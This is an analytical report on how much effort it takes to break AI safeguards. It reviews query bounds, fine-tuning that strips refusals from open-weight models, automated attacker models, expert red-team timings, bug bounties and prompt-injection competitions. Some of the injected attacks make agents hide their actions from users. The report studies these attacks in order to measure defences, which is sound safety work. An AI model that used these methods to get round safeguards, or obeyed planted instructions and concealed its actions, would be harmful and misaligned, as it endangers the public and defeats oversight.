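They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property of the model, such as whether an instruction will get a harmful answer. Let $I$ be the largest amount of information, in bits, that one response can reveal about this property. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, the minimum number of queries is supposed to be

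$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

The argument is that each response can add at most $I$ bits to the attacker's knowledge, so $N$ responses can add at most $NI$. For a 1% chance of failure, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits. That would take at least 664 queries at 0.01 bits per response, or about 66 at 0.1 bits.

The formula can't be right as a strict minimum. Suppose the hidden property is the result of a fair coin toss and a single response reveals it. That response carries one bit, and the attacker needs one query, but the formula demands at least seven. For a property of this kind, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a smaller minimum,

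$$N \ge \frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I},$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. The top of this fraction is never more than 1. The minimum is still inversely proportional to $I$, so halving what each response reveals doubles it.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the inverse relationship on seven models, using jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden instructions or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They estimated $I$ with a separate language model and plotted it against the number of queries to success on logarithmic axes, where exact inverse proportion would give a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. The slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26 for an attack that only paraphrased its starting instruction and ignored the responses, so extra information evidently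 helps only attackers who use it.

Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities behind each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. These totals are poor forecasts for a current commercial system because the targets included small open models and GPT-4o mini, no attack ran for more than 2,000 queries, and a jailbreak counted as a success if a moderation program flagged the answer as harmful in any way. The ratios are more informative because they compare different levels of access to the same models. They suggest that testers who see more than a real attacker would can underestimate the number of queries that attacker needs by a factor of ten or more.

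### Fine-tuning open weights

An attacker who has the weights can change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples. Researchers often measure this effort in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning consistently undid most safeguards for open models within several hundred steps or fewer. Those safeguards suppress knowledge that the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent models from learning it, by filtering text related to biological threats from the training data and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

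The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Testing stopped there, so the study doesn't show how much effort would restore the knowledge. This fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 data-center chips, which would cost only about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge, since the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, applied after training, blocked this, but no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text gains less from the model.

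*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the result using the same models. They rescaled some of the weights, which leaves a model's answers unchanged but alters how fast it learns. After 293 steps, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attack's training examples without rescaling and 69.3% with it. The unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rescaling could also slow the unfiltered model, which then took 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy instead of 125. The filtered model took 150 steps without rescaling.

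Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance, which goes slightly further than their data support. On questions outside the training examples, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, but the gap is uncertain because each had only three runs. They also stopped after 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original test. They do show convincingly that the number of steps an attack needs doesn't depend only on the model. In a single comparison on a much smaller model, rescaling cut the steps needed to recover a removed ability from 280 to 25.

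*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning are vulnerable to simple methods that involve no training. An attacker would probably try those first, so a high count of fine-tuning steps can greatly overstate the effort needed to get harmful help from an open model.

### Attackers of different capability

Automated attacks often use one language model against another, which lets researchers vary the attacker's ability in a way they can't with people. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, so they would agree to act as attackers. Each attacker then used up to four published methods on 50 HarmBench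 requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

The team measured a model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. Scores on the social science questions predicted success best, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. For most targets, success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's.

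To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score $s$, written as a fraction, to $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The capability gap $\delta$ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. The median trend across targets is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}.$$

An attacker that exactly matches its target has a gap of zero and succeeds on about 31% of requests.

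The team then used the formula to forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming a person scores 89.8% on the exam. Such a person would succeed on about 64% of requests to a model that scores 80%, and on 11% of requests to one that scores 95%. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red-teaming will lose its effectiveness as models surpass people.

In support of the trend, a curve fitted to one family of open models closely predicted success rates on more capable closed models left out of the fit. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied, probably because of their safety training, and the team excluded them from the forecast. Newer models may have had more safety work as well as more general ability, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. For prompt injection, Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions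 are sometimes easier to attack.

The forecast for human attackers has much weaker support, because no people took part. An exam score is a doubtful measure of someone's skill at jailbreaking. People can also make more than 25 attempts and reuse what they discover on one request in the next, whereas the automated attacks started afresh each time. AISI's specialists jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model than any in the study. They had privileged access and much more time, so their success doesn't refute the curve, but it shows that the curve implies little about what a determined expert can do.

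### Whether tools replace expertise

A beginner choosing from a long list of published jailbreaks doesn't know which will work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice with a program that tries known jailbreaks on a practice set of about 9,000 requests and gradually favors those that succeed. The program makes only one or a few queries per request, whereas trying all 70 jailbreaks on every practice request would take over 600,000 queries. On new requests, its average success rate across 15 open-weight models was as high as 97%. Using a language model to rewrite requests in more technical terms raised success further.

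This study assumed a beginner attacker without checking whether untrained people could set up the program or use the answers. All 15 targets were open-weight models, so an attacker could instead remove their refusals by fine-tuning. On a commercial service, thousands of harmful practice requests would give the operator many chances to close the account.

The program also depends on experts, because people had to invent the 70 jailbreaks it chooses from. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their automated search found. Existing tools therefore seem to replace skill in selecting and adjusting known attacks more than skill in inventing new ones. But FAR.AI's experienced red-teamer still did far better than random search at selecting attacks.

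That division of labor may not last, since the attacking models keep improving. The best attacking model that Panfilov and colleagues tested scored about 62% on the exam. By their formula, it would succeed on 5% of requests to a model that scores 85%. An attacking model that also scores 85% would succeed on 31%, even if its user were no more skilled.

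## Timed tests with human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues forecast the success of human attackers without testing any people, whereas AISI times its own specialists as they look for universal jailbreaks in commercial models. Expert hours are easier to understand than queries or arithmetic operations, and the British government has already used them to describe how much safeguards are improving. But AISI's hours probably differ too much from one another to work as a unit of effort.

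### AISI's expert times

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares an easier target with a harder one in four cases. The longer time in the second row comes from Davies, who leads AISI's red team.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Chance of such a gap between equally hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 42 | 4.7% |
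| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 | 18.2% |
| Other harmful requests and biological ones, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 6.5% |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 | 12.5% |

The last column assumes that each figure is a single timing and that experts succeed at a constant rate per hour. If two targets take $m_1$ and $m_2$ hours on average, the chance that the second takes more than $r$ times as long as the first in one test of each is

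$$\frac{1}{1 + r\,m_1/m_2}.$$

For equally hard targets, this probability is $1/(1+r)$, and doubling it allows for a gap in either direction. Only the 42-fold gap would be surprising by the usual 5% standard. Even for that gap, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

Only the second model required a new attack, which is a good reason, apart from the timings, to think it was harder to break. The five-hour figure appears in three of the four comparisons. AISI does not name the models, so these three figures could all come from a single test.

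The government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the first comparison as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The data don't fully support that description. If the two models came from different companies, some of the gap may be due to differences between companies rather than generations, since even recent models differed about tenfold.

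Keeping a model's weights private lets a company build strong safeguards but doesn't guarantee them. The open-weight model took 20 minutes to break, and one recent closed model took only 30. AISI notes that open-weight models take about as long to break as the less well-defended closed models.

### Capability and robustness

AISI also compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It measured robustness by the average success rate of attacks selected from a public competition. The R-squared was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies sees a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but attributes the large gains to deliberate investment, such as separate programs that flag harmful conversations.

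Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between a target's capability and its robustness, but their attackers were language models of widely varying ability. A more capable target may resist weak automated attackers yet be little better at resisting attacks that people devised and AISI selected. AISI's comparison also contains no timings, so it is only indirect evidence about whether experts take longer to break more capable models.

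### Later timings

AISI's later figures each cover a single model. The six-hour cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. Those six hours, and the few hours AISI often needed for GPT-5.6, are close to the seven hours in the earlier biological test. But the later figures are for a different domain, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

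OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold. A refusal rate on a company's own test set doesn't measure how long someone would take to find an attack outside it, so the improvement could add either minutes or days to an expert's search. Judging by their titles, none of the AISI red team's publications from December 2025 to late November 2026 reports new expert times.

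The experts' attacks have also changed. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated ones whenever defenders made progress, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that takes six hours to break in 2026 may well have much stronger safeguards than one that took six hours in 2025.

### What an expert hour includes

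Davies calls the time his team takes "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. One problem is that the number of people is unclear, because AISI's report says an expert red-teamer, in the singular, took seven hours, while Davies says "us". Three people working together for seven hours would have done 21 hours of labor.

Human testers also automate some of their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers who, after a model refused a request, used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. An hour of such testing depends on earlier hours of programming. It may also use a lot of computing power, which is not counted in expert hours.

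Experience with a company's safeguards carries over from one test to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that outside testers who have worked on many launches learn how OpenAI's safeguards are built and don't start from scratch with each model. AISI has had similar opportunities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a collaboration on biological safeguards that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. If a team finds a jailbreak in seven hours after months of such work, that figure shows how long one more attack takes that team, and an equally talented newcomer would need longer.

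OpenAI also gave AISI a good deal of direct help:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some protections removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the program that monitors conversations

The company points out that real attackers don't have resources like these. Collaboration can also lengthen the search. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that AISI reported, so the testers then had to find others.

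### Account bans

During the 2025 collaboration, OpenAI switched off the system that bans accounts. This makes testing faster but removes a safeguard that might have stopped a real attacker before the seventh hour. OpenAI says that towards the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many moderation flags that its monitoring would probably have caught the attacker and eventually led to a ban.

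OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion and doesn't say how many flags there were, but the argument is plausible. If each flag had a 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker whose search set off 300 flags would have about a 5% chance of finishing on one account.

AISI says it sometimes tests models before release or with safeguards that differ from those in the public version. Because it doesn't name the models in its comparisons, readers can't tell which times depended on special access or on bans being disabled. A ratio between two times is a fair comparison only if both were measured under the same conditions.

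### When the clock stops

AISI measures the time until a jailbreak succeeds often enough, so the result depends on the required success rate. The 10-minute jailbreak worked on 98% of requests and the seven-hour one on 89%. Raising the second to 98% might have taken another hour or been impossible, so the 42-fold ratio probably understates the gap at an equal success rate. The result also depends on which requests are tested, since AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in a category where they refused others.

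A test can also stop too early and miss an attack that works. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and at first believed that attackers could not use them. According to OpenAI, after further analysis, CAISI's team combined them with a different kind of weakness, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

The opposite problem arises when nobody gives up. AISI has eventually broken every system it has tested, so its times come from professionals who are paid to continue. Most attackers can quit, and a list of times to success leaves out those who do. Total hours can't replace these times because they measure how long people worked, not how long a success took. OpenAI reports over 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, and companies publish similar totals from bug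 bounties.

### Learning, routine attack and innovation

Littlewood and colleagues left open whether an attacker's chance of success per unit of effort stays constant. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) addressed this in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, with experiments that timed students trying to break into a computer system. They proposed that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and rarely succeed. They then try standard methods and succeed much more often. When those run out, they have to invent new methods, and successes become rare again.

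In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which is the pattern a constant success rate per hour produces. Assuming a constant rate may therefore be reasonable for an attacker working through known methods. The assumption fails in the early and late phases, when success is less likely, for a different reason in each.

Suppose an expert's standard attacks succeed at a rate of 0.5 per hour for four hours and then run out. After that, the expert has to find new ideas, which succeed at 0.02 per hour. About 86% of searches would succeed in the first four hours. Someone who assumed the rate stayed at 0.5 per hour would expect one search in 22,000 to be still unsuccessful after 20 hours, but the true figure would be about one in ten.

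AISI's first biological test seems to belong to the routine attack phase and its second to the innovation phase. The ratio of 42 therefore compares the time to look up an attack with the time to invent one, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for the next pair of models. The ratio would also shrink if somebody published the new jailbreak.

The experiments are an imperfect guide to jailbreaking. The students could breach the system repeatedly, which gave the researchers many intervals to analyse, whereas the search for a universal jailbreak ends when one is found. Jonsson and Olovsson also presented the three phases as a hypothesis. Testing it on language models would require the times of many separate discoveries, and AISI has published only a few.

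### Manual and automated attempts

A much larger set of human attempts comes from Crucible, a public site where the security company Dreadnode posts puzzles that users solve by attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles over 400 days. Most puzzles end when the user extracts a secret string, so it is usually clear whether an attack succeeded.

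Only 2% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. About 41% of users solved no puzzles.

Mulla and colleagues used rules, statistics and language models to decide which sessions involved a program. Users solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used a program at some point. The second group includes puzzles where every session was automated, with a success rate of 76.9%, and puzzles where users mixed automated and manual sessions, with a rate of 63.1%.

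Differences between users are a likelier explanation for this gap than the choice of puzzles. People who can write an attack program probably know more about security and may be more determined. Weighting each puzzle's manual success rate by how often people used automation on it gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate, so the choice of puzzles doesn't explain the gap.

Differences in persistence also affect the comparison, because sessions were classified partly by how many requests they contained. Mulla and colleagues automatically labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual attacker. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Some of the automated sessions' 22-point advantage must come from making about 59 times as many attempts, but the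 data can't show how much.

Manual solutions were faster, however, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn against concluding that people are faster, since they tend to write programs only for puzzles they can't quickly solve by hand. Solving time is also measured from the first submission, so it leaves out any earlier programming but includes breaks between attempts, even overnight ones.

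The timings have other faults. The paper says that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of its medians is 7.7. It also reports a manual solving time for one puzzle that its results table shows nobody solved manually. The success rates are more trustworthy. They suggest that a report of effort in expert hours should also describe the tools used, because an attacker supervising a program can make hundreds more attempts in an hour than one typing by hand.

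### From expert hours to novice hours

AISI gives no figure for how much longer a beginner at jailbreaking would take than its expert. The Crucible data can't show this either, because the site did not record its users' training.

There may be no single rate for converting expert time into beginner time. Suppose a beginner needs 40 hours to learn the subject and then works at half the expert's speed. The 10-minute jailbreak would take the beginner 40 hours and 20 minutes, or 242 times as long as the expert. The seven-hour jailbreak would take 54 hours, less than eight times as long. The second model would therefore take this beginner only about a third longer to break than the first, although the experts' times differed by a factor of 42.

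The gap between the two models could instead be much larger for beginners than for experts. A beginner might find clear instructions for the publicly known attack and use it within an hour, but never manage to invent a new one. AISI's figures fit both possibilities, so a ratio of expert times doesn't show even roughly how much a safeguard slows down the less skilled people who make up most of the population.

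To measure how attack time varies with skill, researchers would have to recruit people at several stated skill levels, give them ordinary access to the same version of a model with account bans switched on, and record how long they worked before giving up. Without such data, anyone who uses expert hours to estimate the risk from less skilled attackers has to guess how the two groups' times compare.

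## Bug bounties, public competitions and exploit prices

Instead of hiring testers, a developer can offer a reward and let people decide whether an attack is worth their time. This attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire, and the size of the reward gives a rough monetary value for their effort. But the results are hard to interpret without knowing who looked for attacks and for how long.

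### Cost to break

Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposed measuring software security by "cost to break", the least anyone could expect to spend on finding and exploiting a flaw. Schechter wanted to infer this cost from the price that searchers accept, whereas FAR.AI calculates its dollar figures by adding up the expenses of a search.

A reward can set an upper or lower bound on the cost of breaking a product. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a working attack on its product, and somebody sells it one. The cost of breaking the product is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price. Now suppose the company fixes every flaw people report and keeps offering $5,000 until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less would have tried to claim the reward, so the cost is probably more than $5,000.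 Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time to avoid overpaying.

The lower limit depends on several conditions. Capable people have to know about the reward, be eligible for it and have enough time to search. They also have to expect payment. If a successful searcher has only a probability $s$ of being first and getting paid, a reward $R$ is worth $sR$ to them. An unclaimed reward then only suggests that

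$$\text{cost to break} > sR.$$

If that probability is one in four, an unclaimed reward of $20,000 suggests a cost of more than $5,000.

The finder must also have no better offer elsewhere. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that a developer won't hear about a flaw that would sell for more than the reward on the black market, or one that its finder would rather exploit. Searchers also have to learn how a product works before they can start, even if they end up finding nothing. An attacker who already knows the product has a head start that the reward does not measure.

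For dangerous jailbreaks, the upper limit is doubtful too. It assumes that anyone who sells an attack to the developer would have sold it to a criminal for the same money. Most people who help a company protect information about chemical weapons would presumably refuse to sell to a criminal.

### Anthropic's two tests

The best-documented jailbreak bounties tested Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on machine-written examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. It tested the classifiers first with invited participants and then with the public. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same results for the public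 challenge.

| | Invited participants | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

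In both tests, a universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to every question. In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two days. A team of two used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another winner's jailbreak to be borderline universal, partly because the user had to supply parts of one answer. The other two winners each used several different jailbreaks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system, and the four winners shared $55,000.

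### What zero successes can show

The rule of three also works for hours of searching, provided that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

After 3,000 hours without a success, the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence.

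Even at that limit, a further 3,700 hours of searching would have a 97.5% chance of producing a universal jailbreak. The first result was therefore compatible with the near-certain failure of the same system in a second test of similar length. Nor is the outcome of the public challenge evidence that the second system was weaker. If the rate had been the same in both tests and one success occurred in total, the chance that it would fall in the public challenge was

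$$\frac{3{,}700}{3{,}000+3{,}700} \approx 55\%.$$

The number of hours is uncertain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the effort in the first test from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' own reports. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but they warn that the self-reports may have made it too high. Using the mean, the limit would be one success per 1,600 hours.

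A more serious problem, raised by Littlewood and colleagues, is that hours from different people may not be interchangeable. Going by the 3,000-hour figure, the 183 participants averaged about 16 hours each. Suppose each person worked exactly 16 hours, and a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours of preparation, after which successes come at a rate of one per 20 hours. All 183 people would fail, but someone who worked for 100 hours would have a 97% chance of success. The limit calculated from the pooled hours would put that chance below 10%.

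This example may be realistic. When Anthropic later tested its rebuilt version of the first design, participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

Counting people instead of hours avoids the assumption that hours are interchangeable, but it gives a less useful limit. None of the 183 people succeeded, which implies that at most about 1.6% of similar people would succeed in a similar amount of time. This estimate does not cover people who are more skilled or more patient.

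### How the first result depends on the definition

The first test had no successes because it required a jailbreak to pass on all ten questions. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. Of the 113 jailbreak reports, nine passed on at least seven questions, so a study that required only 70% of the questions would have counted nine universal jailbreaks.

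Some of those nine probably should have failed. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring reports relied on harmless rewordings of the questions or on long, rambling answers that happened to match the grading list. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report passed on more than five questions.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic excluded it because the classifiers had correctly flagged the output, and up to 128 more tokens got through only because of an error in the surrounding software. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. Counting the report as a success would raise the upper limit on the rate to about one per 630 hours.

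Anthropic paid participants a total of $95,000, mostly for partial successes, or roughly $20 per hour on the mean estimate of hours worked. Many skilled people could earn more elsewhere, so some presumably took part out of interest or for their reputation. This strengthens the lower limit on the cost to break, because people kept searching despite the low pay. It also weakens the upper limit from the public challenge, because someone who did the work for fun may not have done it for a criminal at the same price.

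### Why the two tests are hard to compare

The system changed between the tests. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, making it too strict to use as a product. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A system that blocks nearly half of all requests will also block many attacks, so the first result doesn't necessarily apply to a usable version.

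The two tests also differed in who could take part and what feedback they received. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants to the first test. For most of the program, they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anyone could join the public challenge, where an automated grader judged answers on request. Anthropic notes that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much harder and slower.

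The counts of people also follow different rules. The 183 had each sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. The 339 had each passed at least one question, so the count leaves out everyone who failed at the first level. In all, 13,960 people tried the public challenge and spent over 10,000 hours on it. That works out to one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours or so if all of them count as attackers, or one per 3,700 hours if only those who passed a question do.

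Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters and repaired weaknesses as they appeared. The challenge therefore measured how long one fixed version could resist attack, which is more useful for comparing classifiers than for predicting misuse.

### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar bounties for four later systems. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes the answer harder to disguise. The two-stage system uses a low-compute classifier to decide which conversations need a closer look. The production system replaces that first classifier with a check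 on the model's internal activity, which takes even less compute.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

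The rates fall from one system to the next, but the last rate is based on a single jailbreak. Its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, above the measured rate for the rebuilt first design. The participants and questions also changed, so the table is only weak evidence that the production system is the hardest to break.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found no universal jailbreak, so the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate is one per 580 hours. This is looser than the limit for the 2025 prototype, but a more robust system can have a looser limit if it was attacked less.

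The top reward for the two-stage system was $35,000, and nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the program did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort, so the lack of a winner did not mean that no universal jailbreak existed. The experts' time may well have been worth more than $35,000, in which case Schechter's lower limit would still be correct.

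A successful jailbreak may also be worth less than full access to the model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A buyer would presumably pay less for the attack that lowered the score more, but a reward based on whether certain questions receive detailed answers may not reflect the difference.

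### OpenAI's private bounty

OpenAI runs a similar bounty for biological misuse, but outsiders learn much less from it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. The moderation condition makes the task more realistic than Anthropic's, because an attacker who triggers moderation may lose the account.

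In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private program and raised the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 left the program later that month.

Applicants must give their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The 2025 agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. This secrecy makes sense because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. Vetting also keeps out people who might use the program as cover for misuse.

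An outsider therefore can't tell an unclaimed reward from one that somebody claimed in confidence. OpenAI may have raised the reward to $50,000 because nobody had won at $25,000, because it wanted more applicants, or because it now considered a jailbreak more dangerous. Even if OpenAI announced that nobody had ever won, the lower limit on cost would apply only to people who could pass the vetting and were willing to sign. OpenAI could make the result far more informative by publishing the number of active participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes, none of which would reveal how an attack works.

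### The Gray Swan competitions

Competitions with many small prizes produce much more data. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one on AI agents in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical records office. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and the prizes totalled $171,800.

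The paper calls all of these attempts prompt injection, but many came directly from the agent's user, which makes them closer to jailbreaks. Those direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks planted in material that the agent read.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the settings, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all settings within 10 to 100 attempts. These low attempt counts apply to an attacker who already has the collection, and they exclude the month of work by nearly 2,000 people that produced it.

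Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a successor competition with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize fund. This time every attack was planted in outside material, and to succeed in most settings it also had to make the agent hide what it had done from its user. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

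Total successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. Participants could reuse an attack that had already worked, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as a new success. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. A steady flow of successes can therefore come from people reusing a few discoveries, as well as from the constant chance of success assumed in the simplest mathematical model.

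Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 settings, an average of 324 per setting. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have been expected to break about 80% of the settings. They broke only 13, or 35%. Differences in the number of attempts per setting may explain part of the gap, but some settings were probably much harder to break than others, as the mixture models assume.

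Attacks on the best-defended model were also the most reusable. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who spends a long time breaking the best-defended model may therefore need little extra effort to break the others.

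Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to such attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A skilled attacker with the same information could therefore have a higher success rate per attempt than the published figure.

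The competition has held further rounds, up to August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, lists them and mentions a new three-week bounty that targets agents as companies deploy them. This should be more realistic than earlier rounds, which used simulated settings.

### Gandalf the Red

Most competitions let people choose their own targets, so an easy-looking model may attract weaker attackers. Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, partly avoids this problem by assigning targets at random. Players try to make a language model reveal a secret password, so success is easy to verify. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses 279,675 prompts that 15,448 players sent in late 2024. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks, and it varied the order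 of the middle levels.

Their main measure is the attacker failure rate, the share of sessions in which the player never gets the password. A session is one player's attempts at one level, and sessions averaged about eight prompts. Unlike AISI's times to success, this measure includes people who give up.

The last level combined a strict instruction to the model, a filter for certain words and a second model that looked for suspicious behavior. Players could reach this level only after beating each of these defenses separately. Even so, just 2.9% of them beat the combination when the model was a general chatbot, 6.3% when it only summarized text and 6.4% when it kept to certain topics.

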